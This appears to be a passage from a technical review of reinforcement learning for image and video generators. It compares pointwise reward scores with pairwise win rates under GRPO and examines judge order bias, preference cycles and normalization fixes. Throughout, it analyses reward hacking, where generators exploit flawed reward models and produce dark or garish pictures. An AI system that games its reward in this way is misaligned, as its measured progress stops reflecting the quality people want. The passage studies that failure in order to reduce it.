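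If the judge has no preference and guesses, each image wins half of its seven comparisons on average, and the standard deviation of the win rates is typically about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. The spread of the raw win rates therefore partly reflects how sure the judge was. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in spread, so a group ranked by guessing gets the same total weight as one with clear winners.

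### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues compared Pref-GRPO with their pointwise UnifiedReward run, using the same generator and training prompts:

| Measure | UnifiedReward, pointwise | Pref-GRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 63.62 | 69.46 | 5.84 |
| UniGenBench, Text | 34.44 | 47.13 | 12.69 |
| UniGenBench, Logical Reasoning | 32.05 | 44.09 | 12.04 |
| UniGenBench, Compound | 52.32 | 62.43 | 10.11 |
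| UniGenBench, Grammar | 62.43 | 63.27 | 0.84 |
| GenEval | 67.28 | 70.53 | 3.25 |
| T2I-CompBench | 50.20 | 51.85 | 1.65 |

These gains are in percentage points, although the paper marks them with a percent sign. The rise in Text is about 37% of the starting score.

Text, Logical Reasoning and Compound account for about 60% of the overall gain, while Grammar and World Knowledge changed by less than a point. Text tests whether the picture contains the requested words, and Logical Reasoning covers prompts with causes and contrasts. A reward model that reasons before answering should judge both better than one that only writes a score, so this pattern gives some reason to suspect that the new judge caused much of the gain.

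The pictures also looked better. According to Wang and colleagues, the Pref-GRPO model kept FLUX.1-dev's visual style, and its pictures didn't become dark or garish during long training. It scored highest on all four automatic quality measures, including 23.02 on PickScore and 6.52 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. But those measures had also risen in the runs that produced visibly damaged pictures, so the example pictures are more relevant evidence.

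Reward hacking does not easily explain one of the quality scores. The Pref-GRPO model scored 3.26 on UnifiedReward, while the model trained to raise that score reached only 3.14. If the pointwise run had fully exploited UnifiedReward's flaws, we would expect it to have the highest score. Perhaps Wang and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before the worst over-optimization, or perhaps the dark style scored lower on the test prompts than on the training prompts. Either way, the differences in the benchmark tables seem to reflect learning speed as much as reward hacking.

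The main gain of 5.84 points is much larger than the ordinary variation between evaluations. The untrained FLUX.1-dev scores 61.30 in one of the paper's UniGenBench tables and 60.97 in another, and *Pave-GRPO* (2026) reports 59.86 for the same generator. A difference of less than a point could be due to this variation.

### Was it the objective or the judge?

Pref-GRPO changes two things at once. It replaces UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think, and it replaces scores with win rates. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and leaves the rest alone. They had UnifiedReward score every image as before, compared the scores within each group to work out win rates, and trained on those:

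| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Changing the objective alone raised the UniGenBench score by 0.70 points, 12% of the total gain of 5.84. The other 5.14 points appeared when the judge changed. On GenEval, the change of objective accounts for 0.85 points of the 3.25-point gain, about a quarter.

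Even the 0.70 is uncertain, because it is only about twice the difference between the paper's two scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev. Comparisons between the trained models are more reliable than that difference suggests, since they all used the same test prompts and starting noise. But each row appears to come from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed could easily move the result by several tenths of a point.

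Wang and colleagues go further and call relative-preference optimization "the key stabilizing factor", because their pictures darkened much less when they trained on win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. This claim is about reward hacking rather than benchmark scores, so a small gain on UniGenBench doesn't refute it. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, without brightness measurements, human ratings or a count of how many pictures turned dark.

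The pictures are still useful evidence, because slower learning doesn't obviously explain the more natural look of the win-rate run. That run reached a higher UnifiedReward score than the pointwise run (3.20 against 3.14). The cap on outliers might explain the difference in look. If UnifiedReward gave unusually dark pictures unusually high scores, converting the scores to win rates would reduce those pictures' influence on the generator. The conversion would make little difference if scores rose by a small, steady amount as pictures got darker, since the order of the pictures would stay the same.

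HPSv2 would be a good reward model for a second test. The CLIP-based HPS produced no ties in Hong and colleagues' experiment, so converting HPSv2's scores into win rates should produce few. If a run trained on HPSv2 win rates kept natural colours at the same average HPSv2 score, the case for the pairwise objective would be much stronger.

The ablation also does not show why UnifiedReward-Think was the better judge. That model was trained differently from UnifiedReward, writes out its reasoning, and takes both images as input at once. A further run in which UnifiedReward-Think scored each image separately would show how much the paired input matters.

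Evidence from video suggests that comparing in pairs can bring a model's judgments closer to people's, but not for every model. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested vision-language models as judges of generated videos. The best pairwise judge, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs when ties were left out, ahead of every model that scored videos one at a time. Gemini 3.1 was more than ten percentage points behind in pairwise judging, although its pointwise results were competitive. The paper recommends pairwise comparisons for choosing between close candidates and pointwise scores for training reward models, because pointwise scores are better calibrated.

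*GOPO* (2026) isolates the objective more cleanly, in a language-model experiment that kept the same reward model but replaced GRPO's standardized scores with advantages based on each response's rank. The reward was higher than with GRPO throughout training, and a language-model judge preferred the rank-trained model's responses at most steps. By step 175, the rank-trained model had matched the GRPO model's final validation reward, and its responses won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's.

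The 52% win rate compares the two objectives at equal reward, which is the right comparison for reward hacking. If ranks had prevented the model from exploiting the reward model, they should have produced clearly better responses at the same reward. The win rate is close to even, so ranks seem to have made training faster without making the reward a much better guide to quality. This result may not carry over to images, where reward hacking does a different kind of damage, but it fits the small gain in the FLUX.1-dev ablation.

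### Flipping a tenth of the comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO with an unreliable judge by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10% during training, roughly the rate at which people disagree about images. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92, GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12 and T2I-CompBench from 51.85 to 51.03. All three scores stayed above those of the pointwise UnifiedReward run. PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.90, almost to the pointwise run's 22.88.

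Random flips should do little harm. If an image would have had a win rate of $w$, its expected win rate with flips is

$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8\,w$$

The flips shrink all the differences by the same factor, and standardization undoes this. But the flips also add randomness, because some images will be luckier than others. With eight images in a consistent order, the flips account for about 16% of the variance in the win rates, and the true ranking accounts for the rest.

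The test doesn't cover the case most relevant to reward hacking, a biased judge whose wrong choices might, for example, all favour the darker image. It also lacks a pointwise run with comparable noise, so it shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates random errors but not whether it tolerates them better than ordinary GRPO.

### Later experiments with pairwise rewards

There seems to be no independent replication of the FLUX.1-dev experiment. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, repeats Wang and colleagues' account of how normalization magnifies small score differences but adds no new evidence for it. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) uses the win-rate reward with a new reward model. This tests a different reward model under the same objective, so it can't show what the objective contributes.

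*ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trained a video generator on unusual traffic scenes such as a vehicle rolling over, comes closest to a replication. Its usual reward came from a model that compares two candidates. The researchers also tested a model that scores each candidate separately, keeping all other settings the same and training both versions on five scenarios for 200 steps each. The pointwise version improved the videos only a little and sometimes produced artifacts that the paper attributes to reward hacking. The pairwise version gave the vehicles better shapes, textures and lighting.

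This supports pairwise rewards in a second setting, again with example pictures as the evidence. But the pairwise model was also more accurate than the pointwise one on held-out preferences, so the two rewards differed in accuracy as well as form. Converting the pointwise model's scores into win rates, as Wang and colleagues did with UnifiedReward, would have helped separate the effects of these two differences.

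Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, used pairwise feedback to train HunyuanVideo-13B, a text-to-video model. Their algorithm isn't GRPO, and it doesn't compare every pair. It divides the $K$ videos for a prompt into $K/2$ separate pairs and gives the winner of each pair 1 and the loser 0, or both a half if they tie. After 400 steps, they measured visual quality with the automatic scorer that also supplied the pointwise reward:

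| Feedback | Videos per prompt | Visual quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 13.637 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 12.092 |
| Pairwise | 4 | 10.883 |
| Pairwise | 2 | 12.235 |

With eight videos per prompt, pointwise feedback reached a higher score than pairwise feedback. This is expected, because pairwise labels don't record how much better one video is than the other, and each video is compared only once. The result with four videos was lower than with either two or eight, which suggests that individual runs vary by a point or more. The score is an automatic measure, so we can't tell from it which videos people would prefer or whether either run had started to exploit the scorer.

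The run with two videos can't distinguish pairwise from pointwise rewards even in principle. Wan and colleagues base each update on how the rewards vary with the finished videos. For two videos $x_1$ and $x_2$ with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, this quantity is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}(R_i-\bar{R})(x_i-\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{4}(R_1-R_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

Their algorithm then rescales it to a fixed size, so only the sign of $R_1 - R_2$ remains. The update is the same whether it uses the scores or the comparison, as long as they agree on the winner. Likewise, GRPO with two images gives advantages of +1 and −1 under either kind of reward.

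The developers of Alibaba's Qwen image generators reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, fine-tuned the same vision-language architecture in two ways. One reward model learned from people's choices between two images, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The other learned from ratings of single images on a five-point scale, and its score was the average rating it predicted:

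$$R(x,c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, c)$$

Here $p(s \mid x,c)$ is the probability that the model assigns to rating $s$. When they used each model as the reward for reinforcement learning, the one trained on ratings led to pictures with finer texture and fewer artifacts. They suggest that a model learns how good an image is from a rating, but only which of two images is better from a choice. They then used ratings for all their vision-language reward models.

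Both of these reward models scored one image at a time during the generator's training, so the contradiction is only apparent. The experiment tests the data used to train the reward model, not pairwise rewards. It does count against the broader idea that relative judgments always give a cleaner signal than absolute ones. Xu and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the training method, but the annotators' instructions also differed. Those comparing pairs had to put consistency with the prompt first, while those rating single images judged only quality and fidelity, on prompts based on portrait photographs. The evidence is again a set of example pictures.

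Other developers use comparisons to train the reward model but keep pointwise scores for training the generator. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains a reasoning reward model so that its separate scores for a preferred and a rejected image are far enough apart. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) does something similar with about 10,000 human preferences between edited images. Its reward model scores each image several times, and the reward for each of the preferred image's scores depends on how many of the rejected image's scores are lower. This approach avoids comparing every pair of images while the generator trains, but the generator is again maximizing a pointwise score.

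A reward model can also evaluate several images together without scoring them only by wins and losses. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), the reward model for prompt fidelity receives all the images for a prompt at once and checks whether each image meets each requirement. All the images can pass, so a good image doesn't have to lose just because another is slightly better. The generator also trains on rewards for aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness, so its overall results don't show how much evaluating the images together helps.

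*VLIC* (2025), an image compression system, keeps the margin by having a vision-language model compare two reconstructions of an image on a scale from −5 to 5, so a narrow win earns less than a clear one. Experience with language models suggests that graded comparisons have their own problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tried using the strength of the judge's preference as the reward, and found that the reward came close to the maximum even when two responses barely differed. Win-or-lose verdicts worked better than either this reward or pointwise scores, which spanned only about a quarter of the available range within each group.

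Squeezed scores can't be the whole reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch them out again. The comparisons may have ranked the responses more accurately, or the squeezed scores may have been too coarse to separate them. The Beam developers still had to subtract a length penalty because their reward model favoured longer answers.

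## What errors does a pairwise judge introduce?

A pairwise judge's choice can change with the order of the two images, and an image's win rate depends on which other images it is compared with. A pointwise reward model scores each image separately, so neither the order nor the other images in the group can affect the score.

### Order effects

*Think Before You Score* tests whether the order of images affects a judge's choice. Three general-purpose vision-language models chose the better image in pairs from Multimodal Reward Bench 2, then judged the same pairs with the images in reverse order. A reliable judge would choose the same image both times.

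| Model | Accuracy, average of both orders | Pairs with a changed choice | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two. If a model changes its choice, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair adds exactly 50% to the average. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with $a$ as its accuracy on the remaining pairs,

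$$0.620 = 0.559\,a + 0.441 \times 0.5$$

which gives $a \approx 0.71$. The 72-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one when both stuck to their choices. It had the higher average because it changed its choice less often.

Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice 54.7% of the time when the order of the images was reversed. A judge that guessed would do so half the time, so this suggests that position often decided the answer. The judge could have a position bias even though its accuracy was almost the same in both orders (51.3% and 51.5%), because a judge that always picked the first image would be right about half the time in either order if the better image came first in half of the pairs.

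These rates may not apply to text-to-image training. The test apparently used edited images, since the average accuracies match the paper's results for image editing, not text-to-image generation. Qwen3.5-9B was much more accurate on the text-to-image pairs (64.5%) and may have been more consistent there too. None of the three models was trained specifically as a preference judge, unlike UnifiedReward-Think, the judge in Pref-GRPO. The developers used the result to argue for pointwise rewards, which their own model provides.

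Pref-GRPO's judge apparently saw each pair of images in only one order, although Wang and colleagues define the win rate over ordered pairs, which could mean that it saw both. They report that a training step with four groups of eight images made 112 requests to the judge, or 28 per group, which is one for each pair. Judging both orders would have taken 56 requests per group. They don't explain how they chose the order, and they report no test with the order reversed.

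A position bias does more damage when the images in each pair are shown in a fixed order than when the order is random. Suppose eight images are equally good and the judge always picks the one shown first. If the program always shows the lower-numbered image first, image 1 wins all seven of its comparisons, image 2 wins six, and so on down to image 8, which wins none. The advantages then run from 1.53 to −1.53, just as they would for eight images of clearly different quality. If the program randomizes the order for each pair, the winner of each comparison is random, and an image's wins and losses partly cancel.

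Neither random nor fixed order pushes the generator towards a particular look, because an image's number has nothing to do with its content. The effect averages out over many groups, but it wastes training signal. With random order, a coin toss decides each order-sensitive pair, so a judge that changes its choice in 44.1% of pairs when the images are swapped in effect gets about 22% of its comparisons reversed. That is more than twice the 10% that Wang and colleagues tested. For eight images that the judge would otherwise rank consistently, these reversals would make up about 42% of the variance in the win rates, compared with 16% in their test. With a fixed order, the share would be slightly over half, because the errors repeatedly favour the same image. Wang and colleagues flipped each comparison independently, so their test doesn't cover these repeated errors.

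These estimates assume that order matters equally for all pairs. It probably matters most when two images are close in quality, where a wrong choice does little harm.

Judging each pair in both orders would remove a consistent preference for one position. If the two answers disagree, each image gets half a point. The accuracy figures suggest that this is worthwhile, because pairs whose result changes with the order give the generator no useful signal on average. *Think Before You Score* mentions the extra computation needed to judge both orders but doesn't test whether doing so improves training.

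Judging each pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie when the answers differ, would also help with groups of nearly identical images. If the judge's answer depended on the order for all 28 pairs in a group of eight, every win rate would be 1/2 and the group would rightly have no effect. But dividing by the standard deviation makes this protection fragile. If the judge is consistent about just one pair, the winner's win rate is 4/7, the loser's is 3/7 and the standard deviation is 1/28. Their advantages are then +2 and −2, and the other six images get zero, so one comparison out of 28 determines the group's whole update.

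### Preferences that go in circles

A pairwise judge can also contradict itself across different pairs. Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. The judge prefers image A to image B because A has the right colours, B to C because B is sharper, and C to A because C has a better composition. Each image wins one of its two comparisons, so

$$w_A = w_B = w_C = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

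The standard deviation is zero, and the small constant the algorithm adds to the divisor makes every advantage zero rather than undefined. The generator learns nothing from this group, even though the judge picked a winner in every comparison.

Pointwise scores can't produce such a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles in its probabilities for the same reason.

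In a larger group, a cycle usually removes only part of the signal. If the three best of eight images form a cycle and each beats the other five, all three have a win rate of 6/7 and tie for first place. The tie may be the right result when each is best in a different way.

A developer can count the cycles without any further comparisons. Let $s_i$ be the number of wins of image $i$. In any three images that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others, so the number of cycles is

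$$\binom{G}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

A pairwise judge produces a cycle when it prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Eight images contain 56 sets of three, so a judge that guesses at random produces 14 cycles on average, while one that ranks the images consistently produces none. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of cycles for UnifiedReward-Think. A low count would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the judge is sound, because a judge that always picks the first image also produces no cycles if the program shows the images in a fixed order.

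### Rewards that depend on the group

With win rates, the same image can earn a higher reward in a weak group than in a strong one. GRPO's use of the group mean assumes that this doesn't happen. When each reward depends only on its own image, subtracting the average reward of the others makes training less noisy without changing the objective. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this subtraction does change the objective when rewards depend on the group.

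Their result covers any reward that depends on an output and on the set of other outputs in its group, whatever their order. They separate two effects of producing an output $x$:

- $\text{own}(x)$ is the reward that $x$ itself can expect.
- $\text{ext}(x)$ is the total reward that the other $G-1$ outputs can expect when $x$ is in their group.

The main theorem concerns update directions of the form

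$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(\text{own}(x) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces $x$. The direction that raises the group's average reward fastest has $\alpha = 1$, so it counts an output's effect on the others in full. The expected GRPO update, without division by the standard deviation, has $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$. An output that raises the others' rewards also raises the group mean, which lowers its own advantage. GRPO therefore reinforces outputs partly for lowering the rewards of the rest of the group, and Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament. With ordinary pointwise rewards, $\text{ext}(x)$ is the same for every $x$ and has no effect.

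One of their examples uses two answers per prompt and a reward of $q(1+\lambda d)$, where $q$ is an answer's quality, $d$ is the difference between the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for difference. If both answers have a quality of 0.8 and $\lambda = 2$, identical answers ($d = 0$) earn 0.8 each and completely different answers ($d = 1$) earn 2.4 each. In both cases, each reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero and GRPO gives the model no signal that the second group earned three times the reward.

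Gao and colleagues tested the theory only on language models. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult in a given country would, so that its answers would match the spread of opinion there. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model give the same answer almost every time. The squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version of GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08.

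Win rates are an unusual case because the total number of wins in a group is fixed. Each win for one image is a loss for another, so the win rates always add up to $G/2$. This means that $\text{ext}(x) = G/2 - \text{own}(x)$, and the quantity that GRPO increases becomes

$$\text{own}(x) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(x) = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(x) + \text{constant}$$

GRPO still favours images with a high win rate, and the factor $G/(G-1)$, which is 8/7 for a group of eight, only makes the step slightly larger. Gao and colleagues therefore class Pref-GRPO's reward as harmless when used alone. If a developer adds a pointwise reward, the win rate will count for 8/7 of its intended weight, before any division by the standard deviation.

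Their correction would not work here. It maximizes the group's average reward, but the average win rate is always 1/2, so the generator would get no training signal. Pref-GRPO provides a signal by rewarding each image for its own wins, which in effect trains the generator to produce images that beat its current output.

That target moves as the generator changes, and with circular preferences it can cycle. Suppose the generator makes three kinds of picture, with 60% of kind A and 20% each of B and C. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and decides at random between two pictures of the same kind. Against a random picture from this generator, A wins 50% of the time, B 30% and C 70%, so training makes C more common. Once most pictures are of kind C, B has the highest win rate, and once most are B, A does. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that an update based on such comparisons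 need not be the gradient of any objective, so training may not be steadily improving any fixed measure of quality.

### A win rate has no absolute scale

Even a perfectly consistent judge only ranks images within each group. If all eight images in a group show a hand with six fingers, one can still win every comparison and get an advantage of 1.53. In a group of eight excellent images, the one that loses every comparison gets −1.53, and training discourages it as strongly as it would a ruined image.

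Pointwise GRPO has part of this problem too. Shao and colleagues point out that its advantages are the same for a poor group and a good one if the scores follow the same relative pattern. But a pointwise reward model still scores each image, so the developer can plot the average score during training. The average win rate stays at 0.5 whether the images improve or deteriorate, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop training or to compare two runs at the same level of reward.

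The HPSv2 run showed that a pointwise reward curve gives little protection against hacking, but developers using win rates still need another way to measure progress. At regular intervals, they could have the judge compare new images with images the generator made for the same prompts before training. The win rate against those older images would start near 0.5 and could rise. It would share the judge's biases, so people would still need to look at the images.

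A bias in the judge also affects the training itself. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a hidden score $r_i$ for each image. When two images have similar hidden scores, the probability that the first wins is about $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}(r_i - r_j)$. Averaging over all the opponents in the group gives an expected win rate of

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{G}{4(G-1)}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

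where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean hidden score. The expected win rate is therefore just a rescaled pointwise score. If the hidden scores are higher for saturated colours, the win rates will be too, and the generator will learn to produce them.

Pairwise comparison may keep rewarding a judge's bias for longer than pointwise scoring does. Once a pointwise model that rates images from 1 to 5 gives every image a 5, the advantages are zero. A pairwise judge that must name a winner still ranks one image above the other. If it prefers the more saturated image, a saturation of 65 out of 100 beats 60, and later 70 beats 65, until the judge no longer prefers the stronger colours. However, a judge that compares a garish image with a natural one might detect the fault sooner than a pointwise model would.

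Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Think Before You Score* reports an image generator that exploited a pairwise judge in this way. This is weak evidence that pairwise judges resist such exploitation, because Wang and colleagues used only one pairwise judge and *Think Before You Score* trained its image generators on pointwise scores. The Beam developers, who worked with language models, needed a length penalty even with win-or-lose verdicts.

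### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues measured the time needed to compute rewards while training FLUX.1-dev on four H800 GPUs, with the reward model running on another four. The request counts are for four groups per step:

| Images per group | Pointwise requests | Pointwise time | Pairwise requests | Pairwise time |
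|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

The GPUs process many requests in parallel, so the time grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. With 16 images per group, pairwise rewards needed 7.5 times as many requests as pointwise ones and took 4.4 times as long. Wang and colleagues report the increase in time as 3.1 times, but that is the ratio between the pairwise times for 16 and 8 images. They call the overhead moderate, which is reasonable for groups of eight if the rest of the training step takes much longer than the four seconds that pairwise rewards add. Judging each pair in both orders would require 224 requests for groups of eight and would take about 12 seconds, based on the other pairwise times.

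Judging every pair would take many more requests in larger groups. *Think Before You Score* used groups of 24 images in its text-to-image runs. Each group needed 24 pointwise scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 276 requests, or 552 if each pair were judged in both orders.

Comparing each image with a fixed reference image, instead of with the rest of its group, takes only one request per image. An image's reward no longer depends on the other images in its group, circular preferences can't arise within the group, and the average win rate can rise as the generator improves. If the reference always appears first, a bias toward the first position lowers every image's chance of winning, but subtracting the group mean largely corrects this.

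However, a fixed reference becomes too easy to beat. If each of eight images has a 95% chance of winning, all eight win in about two thirds of groups, and those groups give the model nothing to learn from. RewardDance avoids exact ties by using the probability of a win as the reward. It got slightly better prompt fidelity with fixed references than with pointwise scoring, but didn't test fixed references against comparisons within a group.

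Another option is for each image to face only a few opponents. With three opponents each, a group of eight needs 12 comparisons instead of 28, but an image's reward depends more on which opponents it faces. The image that ranks fourth out of eight wins four out of seven comparisons in a full set, but with three random opponents it has an 11% chance of facing only weaker images and getting the maximum reward. *Think Before You Score* raises the same concern but doesn't test it.

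The video experiment by Wan and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons the most, comparing each video with only one other. Its visual quality score was lower than with pointwise feedback, but they didn't run a version that compared every pair, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from using so few comparisons.

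## Can pointwise scoring be repaired?

A developer can keep one score per image and still give groups with nearly tied scores less weight than groups with clearly separated scores. Some researchers do this by changing how GRPO turns scores into advantages. Others try to build a reward model with more reliable scores. Both approaches have improved image generators, but there is less evidence that they reduce reward hacking.

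### Changing the divisor

The simplest change is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. The size of the updates then depends on the units of the reward, so Sun and colleagues divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch instead:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \bar{R} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

Suppose a batch consists of the two groups from the earlier example, a close one with scores from 0.281 to 0.284 and a wide one with scores from 0.1 to 0.4. The scores' distances from their own group means have a standard deviation of about 0.079 over the whole batch. The best image in each group then gets these advantages:

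| Method | Close group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, divided by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Win rates, divided by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Scores minus the group mean | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| Scores minus the group mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 0.019 | 1.90 |

Both changes give the wide group 100 times the influence of the close one. Using win rates avoids this because both groups get the same win rates if the judge ranks the images consistently.

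Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the updates at a stable size, but small score differences can still produce large advantages if all the scores in the batch are close together. In a batch containing only groups like the close one, $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is 0.00112 and the best image's advantage is back at 1.34. This could happen late in training, since the spread of the scores shrinks as the generator improves. A fixed divisor of 0.079 would keep the advantage at 0.019, and the updates would shrink with the score differences.

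Sun and colleagues also suggest filtering out prompts whose images get nearly equal scores, but they leave this for future work. In its simplest form, the filter multiplies the standard advantage by 0 or 1:

$$\hat{A}_i = \mathbb{1}(\sigma > \tau)\,\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

A threshold $\tau$ of 0.01 removes the close group and leaves the wide group's advantages unchanged. The cut-off is crude, because a group with a standard deviation of 0.0101 gets full weight and one with 0.0099 gets none. The right threshold also depends on how large the scoring errors are. A developer could estimate the random part of those errors by scoring the same picture several times, if the reward model samples its written reasoning. Filtering also wastes some computation, because the generator has to make all the images before their scores can be compared.

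The choice of divisor also matters when each denoising step of an image gets its own reward. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) predict the finished picture at every step, score the prediction, and reward the step for the improvement in score. These improvements are large in the early steps, which fix the composition, and small in the late ones. Dividing by a separate standard deviation at each step would inflate the noise in the late steps, so they use one mean and one standard deviation for all steps of all images in the group. They report faster training and a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO. But each prompt still has its own divisor, so a prompt with nearly tied images keeps its full weight.

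### Giving large advantages extra weight

Sun and colleagues think that removing the group's standard deviation is not enough, because noise still affects the generator in proportion to its size. Their super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS) makes large advantages count for more than their share. They return to the problem of finding the best small change $\delta\pi$ in the images' probabilities, but make the penalty for movement smaller where the advantage is large:

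$$\max_{\delta\pi}\;\sum_x R(x,c)\,\delta\pi(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_x \frac{\delta\pi(x)^2}{|A(x)|^{\gamma}\,\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the score minus the mean, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the penalty depends on it. The solution leads to the advantage

$$\tilde{A}_i = \text{sign}(R_i-\bar{R})\;|R_i-\bar{R}|^{1+\gamma}$$

which they combine with division by the batch's standard deviation. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary difference from the mean. With $\gamma = 1$, the wide group's best image would have 10,000 times the advantage of the close group's best image instead of 100 times.

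This helps if large score differences are more reliable than small ones, but it is risky if the scorer makes large mistakes. In the earlier example, the one greatly overrated garish picture in a group of eight accounted for about 7/8 of the group's squared advantage under ordinary scoring and 29% under consistent win rates. With SLAS and $\gamma = 1$, it would account for 99.7%. Win rates therefore limit the damage from one large mistake, while SLAS limits the damage from many small ones.

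Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, a method that applies GRPO to image generators in much the same way as Flow-GRPO. Both runs trained FLUX.1-dev on a weighted sum of HPS-v2.1 and plain CLIP scores. UniGenBench++, a newer version of UniGenBench, has separate tests for short and long prompts:

| Model | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short | Style, short | Text, short | UniGenBench++, long |
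|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.66 | 61.08 | 86.20 | 37.64 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 76.30 | 28.16 | 65.72 |
| SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 82.30 | 28.16 | 68.32 |

SLAS avoided most of the damage that DanceGRPO did. It recovered about 60% of the loss in Style but none of the loss in Text, and it still scored below the untrained generator on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute the long-prompt result to training data with mostly short prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had more room to improve, both methods raised the GenEval score from 0.42, DanceGRPO to 0.51 and SLAS to 0.53.

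Slower learning doesn't explain the better results, because the SLAS run also reached a higher HPS-v2.1 score. Its CLIP score rose steadily too, while DanceGRPO's barely improved, which makes the result harder to interpret. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so the SLAS model may have followed prompts better because it learned more from that part of the reward. The main comparison also has no run that only removes the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra weighting.

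### Adding the score itself

Shao and colleagues keep the division by the group's standard deviation and add a term that depends on the score itself. Their method first estimates a value $Q_i$ for each image at each denoising step. It predicts the finished picture from the current step and the later ones, scores each prediction, and adds up the scores with less weight on those further ahead. The advantage is then

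$$\hat{A}_i = \omega_i\cdot\frac{(1+k\sigma)\,Q_i-\bar{Q}}{\sigma} = \omega_i\left(\frac{Q_i-\bar{Q}}{\sigma} + k\,Q_i\right)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, $k$ is a constant chosen for each task, and $\omega_i$ gives more weight to steps with high values. Shao and colleagues present this as a cure for inflated differences, but the expression on the right still contains the standard advantage in full.

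How much the extra term helps depends on $k$. If $Q_i$ is the image's score and $\omega_i$ is 1, then with $k = 1$ the gap between the best and worst advantage is 2.69 in the close group and 2.98 in the wide one. With $k = 10$, the gaps are 2.71 and 5.68. A large $k$ therefore restores part of the difference between the groups, but the close group never gets less than its standard weight.

The extra term is itself mostly a familiar one:

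$$k\,Q_i = k\,(Q_i-\bar{Q}) + k\,\bar{Q}$$

The first part is the score minus the group mean, multiplied by $k$. The second part is the same for every image in the group, so it has little effect on the average direction of the update, though it makes individual updates more random. Shao and colleagues value this extra term because it lets training continue when all the scores are tied. That could be a drawback for reward hacking, because a tie would otherwise stop the generator from learning to exploit a flawed scorer further.

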